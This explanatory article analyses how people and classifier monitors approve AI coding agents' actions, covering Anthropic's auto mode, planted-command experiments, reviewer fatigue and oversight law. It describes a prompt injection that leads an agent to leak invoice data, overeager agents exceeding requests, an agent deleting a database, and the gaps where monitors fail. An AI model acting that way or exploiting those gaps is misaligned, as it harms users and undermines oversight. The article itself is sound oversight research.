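The remaining 3% is an override rate, which is as ambiguous here as elsewhere. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% between the two accounts is also ambiguous, and Anthropic does not say whether it counted the same kinds of prompt both times.

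Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, so they are willing to say no. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, while there is little to disagree with in a command that lists the files in a folder. Plans are also rarer and written in ordinary language. Any of these differences could partly explain why users reject plans more often than commands.

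Many users have stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice permits nearly everything. The approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users had not already switched off. A harness that keeps asking about harmless commands gives people a reason to stop reading its prompts, just as a browser does when it shows the same false warning every day.

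### Letting software approve the commands

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, began in March 2026 as an optional preview for business teams, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A second language model, the *classifier*, decides whether to approve commands in place of the programmer.

The harness first lets through actions that only read information, along with edits to files inside the project, which a programmer can usually reverse. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. In the March design, it received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so they could not influence it. Anthropic also withheld the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

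The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case at greater length. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its own employees' agents and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
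|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The first two columns give a d′ of about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for both, so the full system is better at telling good actions from bad ones, though it also approves more readily. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because, with a sample of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

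In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant by the request, so they should have an advantage over the classifier if they read the command.

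When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the person. OpenAI's Auto-review works similarly. It refused seven of the 720 requests in the example, and only three of those refusals ended with a question to the user. In a separate test, it refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions.

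### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers took part in what Anthropic describes as a coding study, working in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage. This is the simplest kind of planted error, and each tester saw one.

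Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With a sample this large, chance alone would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Shorter sessions alone would therefore not prevent most of these approvals.

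The 5% figure probably rests on very few refusals. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group, but the overall average sets a limit. If no group did better than 17%, and a share L of testers saw the dangerous command after at least 50 prompts, then

13.6% ≤ 17% × (1 − L) + 5% × L,

so L is at most about 28%. That is roughly 300 people, of whom about 15 refused. If the late group was close to that size, the decline is too large to be chance, but with only 50 or 60 people it would be much less certain.

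### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused six that auto mode had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

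Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%. Having a person also review every prompt would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, while interrupting them each time.

The person contributed so little partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. People refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 200 experiments, assuming the commands were independent of one another. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed looked less alarming.

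Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety assessment would give an estimate that 9.5% of dangerous commands get past both the classifier and the reviewer. The actual figure was 10.4%. The error is small here because people caught so little, but it could be much larger with a good reviewer who tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. By contrast, a reviewer who caught half of what the classifier missed would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%, even if that person caught nothing else.

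To use human review more sparingly, a system could send a person only the actions that the first stage flags and the second clears. In Anthropic's March test, this would have meant about 810 prompts per 10,000 harmless actions, slightly more than Codex users would have faced without Auto-review. A perfect reviewer could have raised the share of overeager actions caught by about ten percentage points. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the overeager actions sent to them would have raised it by little more than one point.

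### How far the result carries

The testers had no stake in the code. A programmer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read a command, so the experiment may understate how well people do at work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a programmer rushing to finish a task.

It is also unclear whether the testers could have recognised the danger if they had read the command slowly. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A comparison group that judged the same commands one at a time, with no other work to do, would have shown whether the testers missed the danger because they didn't know enough or because they weren't paying enough attention.

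Planting only one command kept dangerous requests rare and gave the testers no reason to become suspicious. But a single answer from each person cannot show whether about 14% of them were reliably careful or all of them were careful about 14% of the time. If programmers differ as consistently as the participants in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues did, an employer could assign the most dangerous approvals to those who catch dangerous commands most often.

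Anthropic reported no human false-alarm rate, so it is impossible to calculate how well the testers told dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse all prompts, their d′ would be −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 13.6%, it would be zero. The comparison with auto mode also lacks a matching false-alarm rate, because Anthropic measured the classifier's 0.4% rate on different actions, several months earlier.

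Anthropic does not say whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. If it was not, the late group may have differed from the early one in other ways. For example, people who approve quickly get through more prompts in an hour, so they could be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50, which would explain some of the apparent decline. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only ten or so, the classifier's 116 misses could all have come from one or two of them, and both the 89% and the overlap would be much less certain than the sample size suggests.

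Clearly dangerous commands are also a relatively easy test for the classifier, especially if they were unrelated to the tester's task. Real agents more often go a little too far with something the user requested. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because it does not check edits to files inside the project.

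Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption, and the company reports that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also designed the comparison and decided what to publish. It published the overlap and the classifier's misses, so outsiders can check some of its reasoning, but the article doesn't include the commands or the individual results.

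Even so, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. The lack of real stakes and a poorly chosen sample could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but he notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation that auto mode stopped every prompt-injection attack in a test Anthropic commissioned.

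How auto mode compares with a careful reviewer remains an open question. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. The August experiment does not settle the question, because very few people under its conditions can have been reviewing with care.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from people's own projects, where the stakes were real. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems, and came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

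Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

However, the users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had warned them not to use auto mode in place of careful review on high-stakes systems. If they followed this advice, manual sessions would have included more work on live databases, where any mistake does more damage. At launch, auto mode also worked only with certain recent models, so some manual sessions may have used older models that made more errors. Other differences could favour manual approval. For example, an agent in auto mode can do more in one session and so has more chances to cause harm.

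Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they would be hard to interpret even without these differences. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those 63 and 937 harmless sessions in manual mode, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged the 63 and 2,562 harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto-mode rate would be 2.4%. These match the published percentages, even though the two modes would be equally dangerous.

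Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or how well the model's grades agreed with human judgment. The comparison offers some reassurance that auto mode did not perform disastrously in real use, but it is weak evidence that switching from manual approval to auto mode would cut a given user's risk by more than half. To measure the effect of switching, Anthropic could have randomly assigned the starting mode to users who agreed to take part, then counted harm across all their sessions.

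### Watching and interrupting

A user can also let the agent run, watch what it does and interrupt when something looks wrong. This moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, and experienced users seem to prefer it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

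Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when the work needs correcting instead of approving every step. A programmer who knows the project may well judge the direction of the work better than the safety of an isolated command.

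The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Some of the increase may also come from interruptions replacing refusals, since users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Without a combined count of refusals and interruptions, we can't tell whether experienced users correct the agent more often overall.

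Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other people had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, so the 9% figure is almost useless for estimating the catch rate.

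Interruption works best when mistakes develop slowly. If an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, a user who notices after three can stop it and undo the changes. But a single destructive command may finish before anyone has read it, as when an agent erased a company's database in nine seconds. Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

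The harness could ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, where other companies build their own agents, Claude classified only 0.8% of actions as apparently irreversible. If the same share applied to a coding session, asking about those alone would interrupt the user about once in 125 actions, compared with once in 14 for Codex's sandbox. But the harness would have to recognise irreversible actions before they run, and a harmless-looking script can contain an irreversible command.

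### Whether watching wears down the watcher

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Like Hawley writing about Patriot crews, they say that people lose practice at work that is automated. People also lose *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing and why. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

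Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers used shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, since a user can examine a plan closely and then pay little attention to whether the agent follows it.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The reviewers' declining attention would then make the next model harder to review.

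Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because people need attention and skill to use these too, and explanations can be wrong.

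The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or developers' accounts of their own experience. It does not measure whether Claude Code users become worse at catching errors over months of use. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that people gradually stop intervening. But neither Anthropic's usage data nor the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite show what share of harmful actions a watching programmer stops in time. An experimenter could measure this share by planting a simulated dangerous step in sessions without approval prompts.

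The argument also applies to auto mode, which asks the user for help mainly after repeated blocks. By then the agent may have worked alone for an hour, and the user has to understand both the blocked action and everything that led to it.

### The defaults in late 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. By late November, its documentation described auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Exceptions include older models, organisations with special settings for US health-data rules, and cases where a user or administrator has chosen another mode. Unattended runs start in manual mode, where the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

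Codex had a different default when OpenAI described its settings in May 2026. It worked inside its sandbox and asked the user before acting outside it. Automatic review was optional.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This partly removes a check that Anthropic had praised in February, when it found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Those questions involved the person when the agent's instructions were unclear, and the classifier makes many of its mistakes in the same situations.

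Users can set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier should then block deployment until the user lifts the restriction. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that this protection can be lost if the harness drops the message while compressing a long conversation, as probably happened with Summer Yue's email agent. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings.

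For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves. The experiment did not test that kind of review, and someone who sees one such request a week and must repair any damage may do far better than a tester answering a fiftieth prompt.

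## Experiments that change what the approver sees

Every tester in Anthropic's experiment saw the same kind of permission prompt, so we can't tell from the 13.6% catch rate whether people are bad at this job or the prompt gave them too little to go on. The incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that both the screen and the workload may contribute, since some prompts were uninformative and some users had switched prompts off. To separate these causes, experimenters have to change either the screen or the number of requests and keep everything else the same.

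### The same facts on different screens

The main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that reconciles a company's invoices. The user has told it to send the external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so to see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the request with the earlier copying and the user's restriction.

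Eighty volunteers acted as reviewers, 20 for each of four screens:

- The *short prompt* briefly described the next action.
- The *detailed prompt* added the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The *log* also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The *consequence screen* contained the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the reviewer to judge whether this broke the user's rule.

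Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The d′ values in the table follow from the two approval rates.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
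| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

With the short prompt, reviewers caught 45.0% of unsafe requests and refused 8.3% of harmless ones, so d′ = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26. With the consequence screen, they caught 75.8% and refused 14.2%, so d′ = 0.701 − (−1.073) = 1.77.

People who saw more information refused more harmless requests as well as more unsafe ones, so part of the improvement could be due to greater suspicion. If their d′ had stayed at 1.26 while they refused 14.2% of harmless requests, they would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones. They caught 76%, which suggests that they also got better at telling the two apart.

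The fall in unsafe approvals is too large to be due to chance, but the rise in d′ is less certain. Even if all the decisions were independent, the standard error of the rise would be about 0.28, which is over half the rise. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

In two-thirds of the unsafe requests, as in the invoice case, only earlier steps revealed the problem. The short and detailed prompts did not show those steps, so even careful reviewers could only guess, and the screen was clearly at fault. The other third were recognisable as unsafe from the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Reviewers with the consequence screen still approved seven out of 40 of these, and missing information cannot explain those mistakes.

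The log and the consequence screen contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether the arrangement helps. After adjusting for differences such as task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the rearrangement may not have prevented any unsafe approvals. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven out of 30 with each screen.

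Better information also takes time to read. At the median times, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the consequence screen and 27 with the short prompt. Participants rated the consequence screen as considerably more demanding.

The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They knew their task was to review requests, and half the requests were unsafe. Even with the short prompt, they caught more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers did when a single dangerous command interrupted their other work. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 31-point gap between them is as large as the gap between the short prompt and the consequence screen. Knowing that one's job is to look for unsafe requests may therefore matter as much as the screen.

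The consequence statements in this experiment were also correct. In real use, software would have to work them out by tracking where each file came from. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. With an incomplete record of the agent's actions, it flagged 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. A reviewer who had come to rely on the statements might approve an action whose consequences they left out. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong statements.

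Software that can write such a statement can also block the action. When the researchers let the monitor block actions without human involvement, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52. It also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the monitor cannot settle, along with a note of what evidence is missing.

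### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

A clearer screen can make people more confident without making them better at finding errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Magentic-UI displays a *trace*, a step-by-step record of its actions with screenshots. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

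In the first, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three of them noticed.

The second experiment compared ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, even though an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake such as reading the wrong price.

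In the final experiment, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the trace, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged four answers with this new screen and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong. Those who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary trace, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the ordinary trace. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new screen and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

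The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two correct answers with the old screen and none with the new one. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the redesign on the catch rate.

The new screen may have contributed to the false confidence by putting a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as complete, even if the agent was wrong. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate record of the agent's actions and giving no verdict.

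*Looks Fine to Me* also found that confidence was a poor guide to how many defects people caught. The 36 participants, who oversaw an AI agent, were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. An organisation will therefore learn little about what its reviewers miss by asking how sure they are.

### Watching an agent use a website

People who watch an agent at work can also fail to notice what it ignores. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 16 purpose-built websites, each with a different manipulative design, such as a box ticked in advance or a confusingly worded question. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that clicks and types on web pages, on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator that showed its written plan in one panel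 and its actions in another. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal.

On average across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could move a rate by nine percentage points.

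Part of the improvement came from Operator itself. In an earlier test without human oversight, it had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people overseeing it avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Asking a person therefore seems to have helped, but these manipulations still succeeded nearly half the time.

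The overseers tended to look only at what the agent had selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One participant said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. Eight described switching between the two panels and often missing actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took their attention away from the website.

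The overseers still avoided more manipulations, partly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping is a sensible precaution, but it always counted as a success because every website contained a manipulation. With no harmless websites, the experiment could not measure false alarms, so it cannot show whether the overseers had become more discerning or just more cautious.

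### Fewer requests

If approval is weak because of workload, people should do better with fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

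One group approved or refused all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participants. That group blocked 53.9%, even though seven of those ten actions were unrequested. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. They received about 11 prompts each and blocked 40%.

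The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Participants then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan cannot say why this group approved more than the others, because it differed from them in more than the number of prompts and Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended.

All three groups spent only about two minutes on their decisions and any rules, which is too short to get tired. So cutting prompts does not necessarily help in a short session, but it might still help over a working day. Some of the "errors" were also debatable. In the group that had to review every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate.

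### A model of a reviewer's capacity

Over a longer period, each request may use up attention that a later one needs. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this trade-off. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, refers those at or above a threshold to a person and allows the rest. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests stops a dangerous action with probability

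r(ℓ) = max[r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)].

C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the drop in reliability with each request beyond C, and r_min is the lowest possible reliability. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action through the first 25 requests, 60% of them after 45 requests, and 20% after 65 or more.

Turan applied the model to a list of 125 actions by a coding agent and varied the threshold:

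| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions referred when harm is lowest | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring fewer actions lets more danger past the software, while referring more lets more past the tired reviewer. To see when another request does more harm than good, suppose the software adds one near the start of a long list. The fresh reviewer will stop that action if it is dangerous. But every later request moves back one place, and for 40 of them the reviewer's reliability falls by 0.02. If a share q of those requests is dangerous, the expected number of extra misses is

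40 × 0.02 × q = 0.8q.

The extra request reduces harm only if the action it asks about has a greater than 0.8q chance of being dangerous. About two-thirds of the actions on Turan's list were dangerous, so if the referred actions had the same mix, the break-even point would be about 53%. Asking about an action that is almost certainly harmless would therefore increase harm.

Turan assumed this decline in reliability rather than measuring it in people, and the finding that referring everything is worse than referring some follows from that assumption. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also uses simulated fatigue. Both models may describe real reviewers reasonably well, but neither paper provides evidence of this.

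The 64% to 72% range does not show how many actions a company should refer, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 (66%) as needing approval or blocking. Even software that identified dangerous actions perfectly would have to refer that many. Far fewer actions are dangerous in ordinary work, so the best share to refer would probably be much lower.

Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake and that a tired one never recovers. Anthropic measured a fall in the catch rate during a session, but the rate started at about 17%, not the 100% Turan assumes. If reviewers miss most dangerous actions from the start, limiting their workload cannot solve the whole problem.

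People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. To measure this, Turan had a language model label the list as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. These were AI personas with deliberately different attitudes to risk, so the result does not show how much human reviewers would agree. Yan's experiment gives some evidence that people do differ. Among participants who decided on each action individually, 35% let the agent read private messages and the rest refused.

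### Changes over months, and checks during a task

Records of real code reviews show a slower change than the one in Turan's model. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents on open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

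Over the same period, reviewers approved changes written by people in the same projects less often, so they had not become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But the agents may have improved, and the researchers did not measure how many faulty changes the reviewers let through.

Asking more often can also make each check easier. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time spent confirming steps, finding and correcting errors, and redoing the work that followed. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks during the task, compared with 265 seconds with a single check at the end.

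Each check took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. Turan's model cannot capture this benefit, because in it every request adds the same load, however much there is to read. Total time fell most, by about 29%, when the agent made its mistake early. When the mistake came late, the extra checks increased total time by 4.5%.

Zhou and colleagues count only lost time, and their model assumes that the agent can redo its work after an error. The model suits filling a shopping basket but not deleting a database, where a missed error may be permanent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is thought to be.

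## Building a test of whether reviewers keep pace

An organisation that relies on people to check a machine's high-stakes actions may one day have to prove to a regulator or court that the checks work. European and American rules on human oversight are little help because they set no catch rate or response time for reviewers.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the part on human oversight, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias. The article's only numerical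 requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as those above, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

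Numbers may eventually come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce because it is a state of mind. They argue that a developer cannot just add a notice warning overseers about the bias, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and someone has to check whether the notice works. A single wrong approval would prove little, since attentive reviewers make mistakes too. No standard test for automation bias exists yet, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine records such as the time stamps on decisions.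 Planted errors would give a court much better evidence of what reviewers catch.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which is not a legal interpretation, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. An organisation could test this, but the EDPS does not say how large the improvement must be, and it calls for standard ways of measuring overseers' performance. It also describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, but the 5% override rate does not show whether the officers improved its decisions.

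The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised as ambiguous. The directive also requires realistic testing and makes a senior official responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Those thresholds cover the automation's performance, and the directive's policy on operators includes no minimum decision time or catch rate.

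Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons still need testing, but they are the most likely to leave operators only seconds to decide, as Patriot crews found in 2003.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive's procedures. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the department would limit the risk if it shortened testing or restricted operators' judgment.

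A regulator can set the minimum time a person gets to respond, as UN Regulation 157 does by giving a driver at least ten seconds to take over. Where no regulator has set a minimum, an organisation has to work out its own.

### Setting the deadline and timing the response

Testers should base the deadline on how long reviewers would have to prevent the harm. To measure this, they can run simulated faults in a copy of the system and record when the first sign appears and when it becomes too late to stop the damage. They should do this before timing any reviewers, or they may be tempted to choose a deadline that the reviewers happen to meet.

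They can then present reviewers with similar faults at their usual workstations, during ordinary work. The clock should run until the machine has reached a safe state, and anyone who never responds should count as late.

Suppose five faults leave 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 seconds to stop them, and five responses take 8, 12, 15, 30 and 70 seconds. On average, the faults leave 50 seconds and people need only 27. But any response could coincide with any fault, which makes 25 pairs, and in eight of them the response is too slow. The estimated chance of being late is therefore 32%. A real test would need many more faults and responses, and this method assumes that people do not respond faster to faults that develop faster. If they do, testers should time each response against the fault that prompted it.

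### Waiting in a queue

A reviewer who needs half a minute for one request may take much longer to reach it if others are waiting. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate:

average time to clear a request = s ÷ (1 − λs),

where s is the average time spent reviewing a request and λ is the average number of requests arriving per second. The product λs is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. As it approaches one, the reviewer has almost no spare time to catch up after a burst of requests, and the queue becomes very long.

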